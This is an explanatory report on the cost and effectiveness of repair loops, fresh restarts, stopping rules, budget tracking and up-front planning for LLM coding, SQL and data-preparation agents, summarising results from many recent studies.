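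The methods also used different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Repair used 0, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, and resampling used 0.8, so we can't tell from the difference in accuracy how much the error messages helped. Repair would probably compare better if measured in money instead of tokens, since much of the extra text in a repair call is input, which is cheaper than output.

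In Arimbur's ranking of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the fewest tokens for each point gained through repair, at 9,500. That figure excludes its hidden reasoning tokens, which would raise its total from 162,000 to about 994,000 and its tokens per point to about 58,000, compared with 10,800 for Llama 3.3 70B. The omission does not affect the estimates in the table, because the resampling comparison did not include either Gemini model and Qwen3's reasoning was off.

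### How a failed program can get in the way

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* avoids both problems with Arimbur's comparison, since repair and resampling used the same temperature for retries and both stopped at the first success. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with up to eight retries on each of 378 problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. The table gives the share of problems solved and the total output tokens:

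| Model size | Fresh attempts | Repair with test output | Repair with test output and a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9%, 63,000 | 68.8%, 129,000 | 68.8%, 345,000 |
| 3 billion | 77.8%, 76,000 | 73.5%, 84,000 | 74.3%, 284,000 |
| 7 billion | 82.0%, 49,000 | 81.0%, 55,000 | 82.8%, 122,000 |

Fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size. They also solved the most problems with the two smaller models, but with the 7-billion-parameter model the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Repair appears to have raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but fresh attempts raised it by more.

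The models tended to copy their failed programs. When they could see the previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Seeing solutions to other problems had no measurable effect, so longer prompts alone do not explain the loss. The real test output helped no more than a bare message that the program was wrong.

This copying most harmed models whose first attempts were poor. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20% of the problems on its first attempt. After retries, its solve rate was 13.8 percentage points lower when it could see its failed program and a bare failure notice than when it started afresh. The loss was only 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 71% on its first attempt. Arimbur's results fit this pattern, since Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh samples, while the stronger models did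 at least as well with repair.

Test results can make up for some of the harm of showing a model its failed code. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed, allowing four new attempts at each. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Showing the model only its failed code solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised that to 26, so repair with useful feedback only matched starting again.

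Repair takes less compute when the model rewrites only the lines that seem to be at fault. Jha (2026) tested this in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. A program compared the lines that ran in passing and failing tests, removed the most suspicious ones and asked the model to fill the gap. The model saw the surrounding code but no error message, so the experiment tests small edits more than feedback.

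An edit averaged 22 output tokens, and a whole new program averaged 371. Across three of the models, sixteen edits (about 350 tokens) solved 6.8% of the failed problems, while a single fresh attempt solved 10.1%. In almost half of the edits, the model wrote back exactly the lines that the program had removed. Three of the four models did reliably worse with edits than with the same number of fresh attempts, and the fourth, Gemma 4 26B, showed no clear difference.

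Jha had to use an extended set of tests to find enough suspicious lines. With only the tests a user would normally have, the method could locate a possible fault in just 44 of 488 failed programs. Another 212 had passed all those tests, so a repair loop would have accepted them.

### Database queries that fail to run

Repair did better on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions about databases into SQL queries. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, ran each model's query and, if the database rejected it, sent the error message back to the model, which could attempt up to two repairs. The loop did not change queries that ran without an error, so it could not spoil a correct answer.

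For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this raised the average number of tokens per question by 12%, from 421 to 472. It triggered a repair on 114 of the 1,534 questions and corrected 26 of them, which raised the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. The extra tokens come to about 3,000 for each additional correct answer.

Beskorovainyi then had the same model write five queries for each question, repaired any that failed, and chose the most common result. This used 2,358 tokens per question, about five times as many as a single query with repair. Accuracy fell by 0.07 points in one setting and rose by 0.13 in another, where the prompt left out tables that seemed irrelevant. Both changes are well within the variation between runs. Voting can correct occasional slips, but it can't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

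Repair was less efficient with weaker models. CodeLlama-7B's first query failed to run on 634 questions, and repair corrected 53 of them. Repair raised average use from 557 to 1,012 tokens per question, which works out to about 13,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

On BIRD, 95% of the queries that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still got wrong after repair ran without an error but returned the wrong rows, so there was no error message to guide further repair. Some of the original errors may have been avoidable, because the prompt listed column names containing spaces without the quotation marks they need in SQL and gave no data types.

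The experiment did not test discarding a rejected query and writing one new query instead of repairing it. Based on the reported totals, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used about 690 tokens on each question that needed repair and corrected 23% of them. A new query takes about 420 tokens, so starting again would correct more questions per token than repair if the new query were right more than 14% of the time. The model was right on 55% of all questions, but its success rate would probably be lower on those where its first query failed.

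### Which failures are worth repairing

An error message is most useful when it identifies something the model would be unlikely to get right by trying again. If a database error shows that a column does not exist, the model can correct the name and keep the rest of the query. But if a program returns 17 instead of 12, the mistake could be almost anywhere in the code. The repair rates of 77% for name errors and 45% for failed assertions reflect this difference, although name errors may also be easier to avoid in a fresh attempt.

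Repair is also more worthwhile when the answer is long and the fault is small. The table below compares the costs of a fresh attempt and a 100-token edit at the Opus 5.5 prices, without caching. It assumes a 500-token request and a 300-token error report. The last column applies the earlier rule that repair is better when it gives a higher chance of success for the same money.

| Answer | Fresh attempt | Repair | Repair is the better buy if its chance of success is at least |
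|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token function | 0.40 cents | 0.56 cents | 1.4 times that of a fresh attempt |
| 3,000-token program | 6.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 0.28 times that of a fresh attempt |
| 100-token function, after 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.4 cents | 4.6 cents | 1.04 times that of a fresh attempt |
| 3,000-token program, after 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 10.2 cents | 5.7 cents | 0.56 times that of a fresh attempt |

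For the short function, repair has to be more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt to save money, because the model must read the old code and the error report and then write just as much code. For the long program, repair can be much less likely to succeed and still save money, as long as the agent edits the file rather than rewriting it. Reasoning reduces the relative difference in cost because both repair and a fresh attempt require it.

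The experiments in this section mostly used short functions and queries, which are the least favourable case for repair. Jha cites one result from longer tasks, in which Luan and colleagues examined 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Intervening at the point where a run seemed to go wrong rescued 20% of them, while rerunning without guidance rescued 7%.

Starting again is more promising when the whole approach is wrong. Suppose a delivery-planning program tries every possible order of stops and runs out of time. The task needs a different method, but a model given this code may just make the loop a little faster. Models tend to copy failed programs, which makes such small changes likely.

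An agent can also choose whether to repair or start again based on the error. For weaker models, Arimbur suggested repairing faults that are easy to diagnose and drawing fresh samples after a failed assertion, but did not test this combination.

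## How many repair rounds are worth paying for?

For short programs with tests, the first three or four repair rounds usually bring most of the improvement. Whether to continue after that depends on why the remaining attempts are failing. Stopping an agent that is working on a large project requires more caution, because it can mean losing the results of a long search through the code.

### Ten rounds of repair

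Kiecker and colleagues let repair loops run for up to ten rounds, well past the usual limit of three or five. They tested four published tools and a plain baseline that imitates a person pasting errors back into a chat. They ran each with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini, all inexpensive models.

The table shows how much each round raised the success rate relative to the round before, averaged over the three models. The values in the last column are approximate because they come from multiplying those averages together.

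| Setup and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Share of ten-round successes reached by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 79% |
| INTERVENOR, writing programs | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 96% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 99% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99% |
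| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 98% |

With a limit of three rounds, the published tools would have lost at most 4% of their eventual successes, while the plain baseline would have lost about a fifth.

Relative gains can mislead when the starting rate is near zero. Going from 1% to 4% is a 300% gain but solves only three more tasks in a hundred. Going from 60% to 75% is a 25% gain and solves fifteen more. The 871% in the last row mainly reflects how rarely the first attempts succeeded. The success rate grew nearly tenfold over the ten rounds, so it must have started below 11%, since it cannot exceed 100%.

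The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter worked on the same MBPP problems. With the tests in the first prompt, about 94% of the eventual successes came on the first attempt and 4% in the first repair round. Without the tests, 9% came on the first attempt and 77% in the first repair round. MBPP's short descriptions often leave out the function name that the tests use, so many of the early failures probably had little to do with programming skill. The first repair round largely supplied information that the first prompt could have included.

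The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. With LDB, Qwen3.5 started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, but both levelled off at about the same height. Kiecker and colleagues attribute the differences between tools to how each one checks answers and what feedback it gives. But they did not repeat every run, and stronger models may need fewer rounds.

Returns don't always fall so early. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models repaired software packages that failed to build on a different type of processor. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max all gained more in the third round than in the second. A build often stops at its first serious error, so fixing one fault may reveal the next.

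In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had four models translate 151 descriptions of engineering systems into a formal modelling language and repair each translation until a checker found no errors. The checker accepted 51% of the 604 first attempts and eventually accepted a version of every translation, most within a few rounds. The checker tested whether modelling software would accept the translation, which is easier than showing that it describes the right system.

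### Why later rounds fix less

Harder remaining problems and the model's tendency to copy its failed attempts can each produce the same falling curve.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a mathematical model of the harm done by keeping failed attempts in view. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀, and every later attempt, made with the failure still in view, succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

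*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)].

Yang fitted this model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The fit gives *p*₁, the chance of success on an attempt that follows a failure, as 11.3%, which would mean that seeing a failed attempt drastically lowers the chance of solving the task.

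But a formula with two adjustable numbers will fit two results perfectly whether or not its explanation is right. An agent that succeeds 94% of the time on 81% of the tasks, and never on the rest, would produce the same two scores even if its history did it no harm. In Yang's other data, OpenHands rose from 26.8% with one attempt to 44.1% with five fresh attempts, whereas the prediction was 79.0% if all tasks were equally difficult. The agent never saw its earlier failures, so they could not have caused this 35-point shortfall, which is twice Verdent's.

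Task difficulty explains much of the pattern. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and agent. Repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.82.

To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to compare another repair with a fresh attempt on the problems still unsolved after a given round. If both do equally badly, the problems are hard. If the fresh attempt does better, the history of earlier attempts is making repair less effective.

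### Fresh starts within the same six attempts

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, came close to this test. They first gave 18 models six attempts at each HumanEval problem, one draft and five repairs, and fitted the success of successive attempts to a curve:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−λ*t*).

*E*₀ is the first attempt's success rate, *t* is the number of repairs so far and λ measures how quickly success falls. The number of repairs before effectiveness has dropped by θ percent is

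ln[100/(100 − θ)]/λ,

rounded up. For Llama 3.1 8B, with λ = 1.11, effectiveness falls by half after one repair and by 80% after two. Qwen2.5-Coder, with λ = 0.46, takes two and four repairs.

Adnan and Kuhn then repeated the experiment with nine of the models, clearing the conversation at one of these two points and giving the model only the original problem. The total stayed at six attempts. These are five of the nine results:

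| Model | No restart | Restart after a 50% drop | Restart after an 80% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The later restart helped all nine models, by 3.5 points on average. The earlier restart helped seven, while the other two each solved one fewer problem, and the average gain across all nine was 4.0 points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's token use fell from about 108,000 to 89,000, and Codestral's from 97,000 to 94,000.

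Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more problems with the earlier restart. Difficulty alone would not explain this gain from clearing the history, so for models like this one, the failed attempts were evidently part of the reason returns fell. The stronger models gained at most a few problems, which could be due to chance. The experiment did not test six fresh attempts, the option that did best with small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*.

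The curve is a poor guide to which models are good at repair, because it includes the first attempt. Llama 2 7B solved only 3.7% of the problems at first, so its success rate had little room to fall. On its fitted curve, effectiveness takes 14 repairs to drop by 80%, although its success rate reached only 11% after five.

### A fixed limit or a repeated error

A fixed limit on rounds caps the cost of every task, but it stops a loop that is making progress at the same point as one that is stuck. On HumanEval, three of the seven models Arimbur tested gained nothing from the fourth round.

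A program can also watch for repetition. The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) works as follows:

1. It records each tool call as a fingerprint of the tool's name and exact inputs.
2. It compares the new fingerprint with recent ones.
3. If the same call keeps recurring, it pauses the agent and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop.

If an agent keeps trying to open a missing file, this catches it within three repetitions. But this misses an agent that rewords its mistake each time, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests stopping when a measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests, has not improved for several steps.

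Stopping failed runs early could save a lot. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding-agent runs that never recovered from an error. Only 18% of these runs ended soon after the error, while the other 82% continued without making progress. However, the researchers identified the unrecoverable error after the run had ended, and a program would have to recognise it during the run.

An agent that stops on an error can also abandon work that would have succeeded. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes temporary failures, where the agent should repeat the same call, from errors that need a corrected input and errors the agent cannot fix. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents that could hand a problem back to the user faced a fault that lasted only two calls. They gave up and returned an empty patch in 10 of 816 runs. That loss is small, but a rule that stopped at the second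 identical error would have ended many more of those runs.

### When the checker makes mistakes

If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, another round can do harm. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turned this into a stopping rule. Suppose that a repair fixes a wrong answer with probability α and spoils a correct one with probability β. If the current answer is correct with probability *b*, one more round changes the chance of success by

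(1 − *b*)α − *b*β.

Another round of self-correction raises accuracy only while *b* is below α/(α + β), the level at which accuracy settles if the rounds continue. With the figures used earlier (α = 20%, β = 5%), the loop should stop once *b* passes 80%.

To estimate *b*, the program runs the checker several times. Suppose that 60% of first answers are correct, and that the checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts an answer three times out of three, the answer is 97% likely to be correct, so the loop stops. If it accepts the answer two times out of three, that probability is 75%. Another repair would then raise it by only about 1.2 percentage points, which may not justify the cost.

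On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, this rule beat a fixed five rounds by 60.6 points while using 0.72 rounds on average. The five-round loop must therefore have finished below 40% accuracy, so repair did far more harm there than in most of the loops described so far. Setting up the rule requires up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair. If the checker can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the estimates become unreliable, and Wu and colleagues keep the old answer unless the new one scores clearly better.

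### Restarting from an empty context

A model that restarts on a HumanEval problem loses only a few lines of code. In a large project, an agent that restarts also has to find the relevant files again. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the effect of restarting by replaying their recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, a program stopped the runs that looked least promising and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, limited to the tokens left in the budget.

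Letting the original run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of the 224 settings tested. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks using an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the less promising half of the runs solved 20.7% using an average of 69,900.

Part of the problem was choosing which runs to stop. At 20,000 tokens, the program was no better than chance at separating successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task, even though 88% of the runs in the largest dataset had already executed a test. These restarts also interrupted work in progress, whereas Adnan and Kuhn restarted only after a program had failed its tests.

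Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show why even a good alarm may not help. Let *s* be the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, and *f* the chance that a fresh one would succeed with the remaining budget. If an alarm catches a share *d* of failing runs and wrongly interrupts a share *e* of successful ones, restarting on every alarm changes the success rate by

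(1 − *s*)*df* − *se*(1 − *f*).

With *s* = 50%, *d* = 90% and *e* = 10%, the alarm is right 90% of the time. Restarts then raise the success rate by 35 percentage points if a fresh run has an 80% chance of success, but lower it by 5 points if a fresh run has no chance.

The best time to restart also varies between models. Jain and Vedam gave agents 30 model calls for each of seven bug-fixing tasks and estimated the effect of restarting after the 16th. Restarting raised the estimated success rate by 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a gain that depended on a single failed run, but lowered it by 42.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed longer to finish.

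A compromise is to restart but keep the useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a small model to predict failure, waits until the agent has gone five steps without an edit, and passes the edits to a new attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues cite its results with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% with restarts from scratch and 71.8% with restarts that kept the edits. The method used 20.5% to 43.8% more tokens. Stopping unpromising runs without replacing them saved up to 20.4% of tokens but lost about 5% of the successes.

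Clearing an agent's conversation while keeping its files does not always help. Jain and Vedam did this whenever an agent had made three invalid tool calls in a row. The agents solved none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and their runs cost 56.7% more. Agents can also waste steps when they have no record of earlier bugs. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), 46.0% of the steps in a branching search ran into bugs that another branch had already encountered, but only 7.8% did when the branches shared a record of past debugging.

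### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Agents usually don't know how many steps they have left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed every tool result with a short message giving the number of calls used and remaining. The first message also includes advice on how to act when the budget is plentiful or nearly gone.

They tested this Budget Tracker on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Gemini 3 Flash:

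| Limit on tool calls | Tasks solved, no tracker | Cost per task | Tasks solved, with tracker | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 18.50 cents | 55.4% | 18.88 cents |
| 60 | 53.2% | 20.40 cents | – | – |
| 70 | 63.0% | 21.59 cents | 70.0% | 23.31 cents |

With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker reduced the cost per solved task from 50 cents to 34 cents. Agents without it used 46 calls on average, so many probably ran out before finishing a fix. With a limit of 70, the cost was 34 cents without the tracker and 33 cents with it.

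The results without the tracker also show the danger of a tight call limit. Raising the limit from 50 to 60 calls added 1.9 cents per task and let the agents solve another 16.4% of the tasks. Each additional success cost about 12 cents, which made the last few steps some of the best value in the run.

The tracker can also lead an agent to do more work. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of ten calls per tool answered 10.3% correctly at 5.2 cents per question. With the tracker, it answered 12.8% correctly at 6.8 cents. Without the tracker, it needed a limit of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents.

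Liu and colleagues' fuller system, BATS, also checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question. It then accepts the answer, continues, or changes direction if it finds a contradiction or too little budget remains. Before continuing or changing direction, it replaces the history with a summary that includes the reasons for any failure. On a Chinese version of BrowseComp, BATS exceeded 37% accuracy at about 23 cents per question, while voting among independent runs cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar score.

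## Does more care at the start save money later?

Planning or reasoning for longer before the first answer rarely saves enough on repairs to cover its own cost. It can still be worthwhile if it prevents errors that the checker would miss, spares people from reporting faults, or gives an agent a clear point at which to stop checking its work.

### Querying an astronomy database

ALeRCE is a Chilean-led service that classifies changing objects in the night sky, such as exploding stars, from telescope alerts. Its database has 25 tables and 304 columns, so searching it takes some knowledge of both the database and the query language SQL. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns astronomers' questions into queries. The researchers tested it with thirteen models on 52 questions, running the whole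 set ten times.

They compared two ways of writing a query. In both, the model starts by choosing the relevant tables and columns. In the direct method, it then writes the query. In the step-by-step method, it judges whether the question is simple, medium or hard, and writes a plan before the query if the question is medium or hard. With either method, the model gets one repair attempt if the database reports an error or the query runs for more than two minutes.

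These are the average costs of one run through all 52 questions:

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.6, direct | Claude Opus 4.6, step-by-step | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tables and columns | $0.23 | $0.23 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Judging difficulty | – | $0.43 | – | $0.04 |
| Planning | – | $1.07 | – | $0.06 |
| Writing the query | $1.19 | $1.05 | $0.20 | $0.08 |
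| Repair | $0.13 | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Total | $1.55 | $2.87 | $0.30 | $0.27 |

With Opus 4.6, judging difficulty and planning added $1.50 to the cost, but saved 14 cents on writing queries and 4 cents on repair. Eliminating every repair would have saved 13 cents, so by the earlier break-even rule, planning could not have paid for itself through savings on repair.

Of the six models with published costs, only Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper to run with the step-by-step method. The extra stages added 10 cents, but writing the queries cost 12 cents less. Repair cost only a cent less. For the other five models, the step-by-step method raised the total cost by 40% to 85%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cost of repair also rose, from 8 to 11 cents.

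The next table gives the share of Opus 4.6's queries that returned exactly the right rows:

| Questions | Direct | Direct, with repair | Step-by-step | Step-by-step, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (32) | 84% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Medium (10) | 25% | 40% | 38% | 44% |
| Hard (10) | 40% | 48% | 53% | 59% |

On simple questions, repairing a direct query worked as well as writing it step by step without repair. Over the whole set, both approaches returned the right rows for about 39 of the 52 questions, but the direct method with repair cost $1.55, while step-by-step writing without repair cost $2.78. Adding repair to the direct method was good value, producing about five more correct results for 13 cents, or 2.5 cents each. With repair already in place, switching from direct to step-by-step writing produced another 2.5 correct results for $1.32, or 53 cents each.

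The case for a more careful first attempt is stronger when results are judged on their columns as well as their rows. On simple questions, direct queries with repair included all the requested columns 81% of the time, compared with 94% for step-by-step queries without repair. A query that leaves out a column still runs normally, so it never triggers a repair. The same is true when the model confuses two columns with similar names, misunderstands the question or lacks specialist knowledge. Whether 53 cents is worth paying therefore depends on how much a wrong result would harm the work of an astronomer who may not notice that anything is missing.

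Repair worked well on the errors that reached it. Most of Opus 4.6's failed queries timed out, often because they lacked a condition limiting how much data to search. Repair fixed all but one of the other errors. The repair prompt for slow queries listed conditions to check, and some of that advice could go into the first prompt, just as tests can go into the first prompt for programming tasks.

A cheaper form of care is to put solved examples in the prompt. With three examples chosen for their similarity to the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct method got 94% of rows right on simple questions, up from 86%. Its score rose from 42% to 60% on medium questions and from 36% to 48% on hard ones. But when Opus 4.6 already worked step by step, adding three examples lowered its score on hard questions from 59% to between 38% and 58%, depending on how Estévez and colleagues chose them.

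### The average repair and the worst one

Repair accounted for only 7% to 21% of the direct method's average cost across the six models with published costs. But a single repair can use far more tokens than writing the query it is meant to fix. With GPT-5.2 and the direct method, the largest repair used 28,877 tokens, while the largest query-writing step used 15,363.

The step-by-step method cut GPT-5.2's largest repair to 5,303 tokens and its largest total for one question from 42,671 to 19,357. Someone who has to guarantee a price for each question might accept a higher average cost for a lower maximum. But the largest total fell for only four of the twelve models with published figures. It rose for the other eight, including GPT-5, where it went from 26,655 to 58,071 tokens. Planning adds tokens to difficult questions whether or not they later need repair. Each maximum also comes from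 a single unusual case, so another ten runs could give very different figures.

### Planning and retrying in data preparation

Errors that trigger no warning are also common in data preparation, which means turning raw files into tables for analysis. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested agents on files with hidden traps, such as inconsistent units or incomplete coverage. One file listed the members of the S&P 500 index, with all the companies for each date in a single cell. An agent that read only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that followed one stock instead of the whole index.

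Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own and in a loop with four stages:

1. The model reads the task and lists the goals, the likely input files and what the answer should cover.
2. An agent does the work with this list in its instructions.
3. The model checks the submitted answer, alongside the result of an automatic format test.
4. If the check fails, the agent tries again with a list of corrections, or the program refers the problem to a person.

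The loop raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.90 and used about 1.36 times as many tokens per task. From the transcripts, Chen and Arifuzzaman attributed the gain of 0.181 to these sources:

| Source | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Planning | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers with an extra layer of formatting | +0.087 |
| Retrying after a failed check | +0.011 |
| Tasks on which the loop did worse | −0.019 |

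Planning therefore accounted for about 57% of the gain and retrying for about 6%. Nearly half came from fixing a formatting problem unrelated to care. Without the loop, Haiku had put 15% of its answers inside an extra layer of formatting, and the receiving program rejected them. Reading those answers more tolerantly uses no tokens. The size of this effect is uncertain because only about 30% of the rejected answers were still available for rescoring. Chen and Arifuzzaman estimate it at 14% to 71% of the gain, and if the true figure is near the top of that range, planning would account for less of it.

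Retrying may have helped so little because the check was weak. The model read the answer and the format result but ran no tests on the data, so it had little chance of discovering that 499 companies were missing. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest giving it such tests. Their result is evidence against retrying based on self-criticism, but it is only weak evidence about retrying after a good external check.

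Paying for a stronger model is another way to improve the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the loop scored 0.82 at about four times the list price of Haiku with the loop, although Sonnet fully passed slightly more tasks (67% against 62%). The loop did not help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not use the plan well, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of context before it finished.

### Planning a code change

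A plan can also shorten the checking that follows an edit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed faults from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real software, it used about two thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit. It made about 31 more calls to reread files, inspect its changes and run tests before stopping. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this checking by having the agent state in advance what a finished repair would look like.

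FlowPlan gives the agent maps of the function it is working on. One shows the possible paths through the code, and another shows how values move from one line to the next. The agent marks the suspected fault and records its planned change, such as adding a condition. After the edit, a program redraws the map and compares the actual change with the plan. If they match and no function outside the plan has changed, the agent can stop.

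In one task, a caching function used a database row without checking that the row existed. The agent planned a check for a missing row, added it, confirmed that the new map matched the plan, and stopped after 10 calls and 190,000 tokens. The ordinary agent also fixed the fault, but it used 45 calls and 2.32 million tokens.

Sepidband and colleagues tested both versions of the map in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the models at low reasoning effort. The table gives the results for the version that shows paths through the code. SecBench is a set of security faults in C and C++ programs. The last column is calculated from the published token counts, using the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier.

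| Benchmark and model | Tasks solved, ordinary agent | Tasks solved, FlowPlan | Tokens relative to ordinary agent | Cost relative to ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 46.8% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% | 58.7% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SecBench, Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% | 30.8% | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 56.3% | 0.72 | 0.91 |
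| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 70.6% | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| SecBench, Sonnet 5 | 37.9% | 42.0% | 0.94 | 1.14 |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. FlowPlan used fewer tokens in every setting, but the savings in money would be smaller, because most of the tokens it saves are cheap cache reads. Its instructions and maps also add text to the conversation, which costs much more to store than to reread. On SecBench, where the ordinary agent made only about 15 calls, the cost of this added text would exceed the savings at Opus 5.5 prices. A smaller discount on cache reads would improve FlowPlan's cost relative to the ordinary agent's.

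With Haiku on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, about three quarters of the token savings came after the first edit, so the plan mainly helped the agent decide when it had finished. However, an edit can match the plan even when the plan is wrong. Across all Haiku runs, 91% of edits matched the agent's own plan, but only 39% of plans matched the benchmark's reference repair, and another 21% matched part of it. Some of the rest were valid alternatives, but an agent with a mistaken plan could also carry it out perfectly and stop.

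Success rates stayed about the same despite this, which suggests that much of the ordinary agent's late checking achieved little. Sepidband and colleagues also tried simply telling the ordinary agent not to run any programs. Token use fell by 19% to 44%, again with no significant change in success. With Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified and SecBench, this instruction saved more tokens than FlowPlan did.

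### Paying for more reasoning effort

The most direct way to spend more on a first attempt is to raise the model's reasoning effort, a setting several laboratories offer to control how much a model reasons. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, compared this with giving the agent a testing tool. Agents built the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts cards about its recent work and drags them between columns.

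A person checked each version against 14 requirements. When one failed, the person described the fault without suggesting a fix, and the agent tried to repair it. The comparison of effort levels used Claude Opus 4.7 at its High and xHigh settings, with six runs in each setup:

| Setup | Faultless first versions, High | Median cost, High | Faultless first versions, xHigh | Median cost, xHigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
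| Standard | 2 of 6 | $3.06 | 6 of 6 | $3.33 |
| With a browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | $4.34 | 6 of 6 | $5.59 |
| With long design instructions | 0 of 6 | $4.28 | 4 of 6 | $5.17 |
| With short design instructions | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | 1 of 6 | $4.73 |

In the first three setups, the higher setting raised the number of faultless first versions from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. The corrections the person had to request fell from 16 to 3, but the median cost rose by between 9% and 29%. These costs appear to cover the whole session, including repairs, so the tokens saved on repairs did not offset the extra tokens used by the higher setting.

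More care at the start did save people's time. In the standard setup, the six High runs needed four corrections and the xHigh runs needed none. The xHigh runs cost 27 cents more each, or about 40 cents for each correction avoided. At a wage of $50 an hour, 40 cents pays for about half a minute, which is less time than most people would need to find and describe a fault. The 40-cent figure is uncertain because individual High runs cost from $2.22 to $3.96.

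More effort made no difference with the short design instructions, which Mehta tested several weeks later and left out of the main comparison. The share of faultless first versions rose with more effort from 28% to 89% without those runs, and from 25% to 71% with them. Both sets of design instructions led the agent to write more elaborate interfaces, and across all the Claude Code runs, dragging cards failed more often in versions built with design instructions. In one run, the agent traced a dragging fault to a decorative blur effect it had added.

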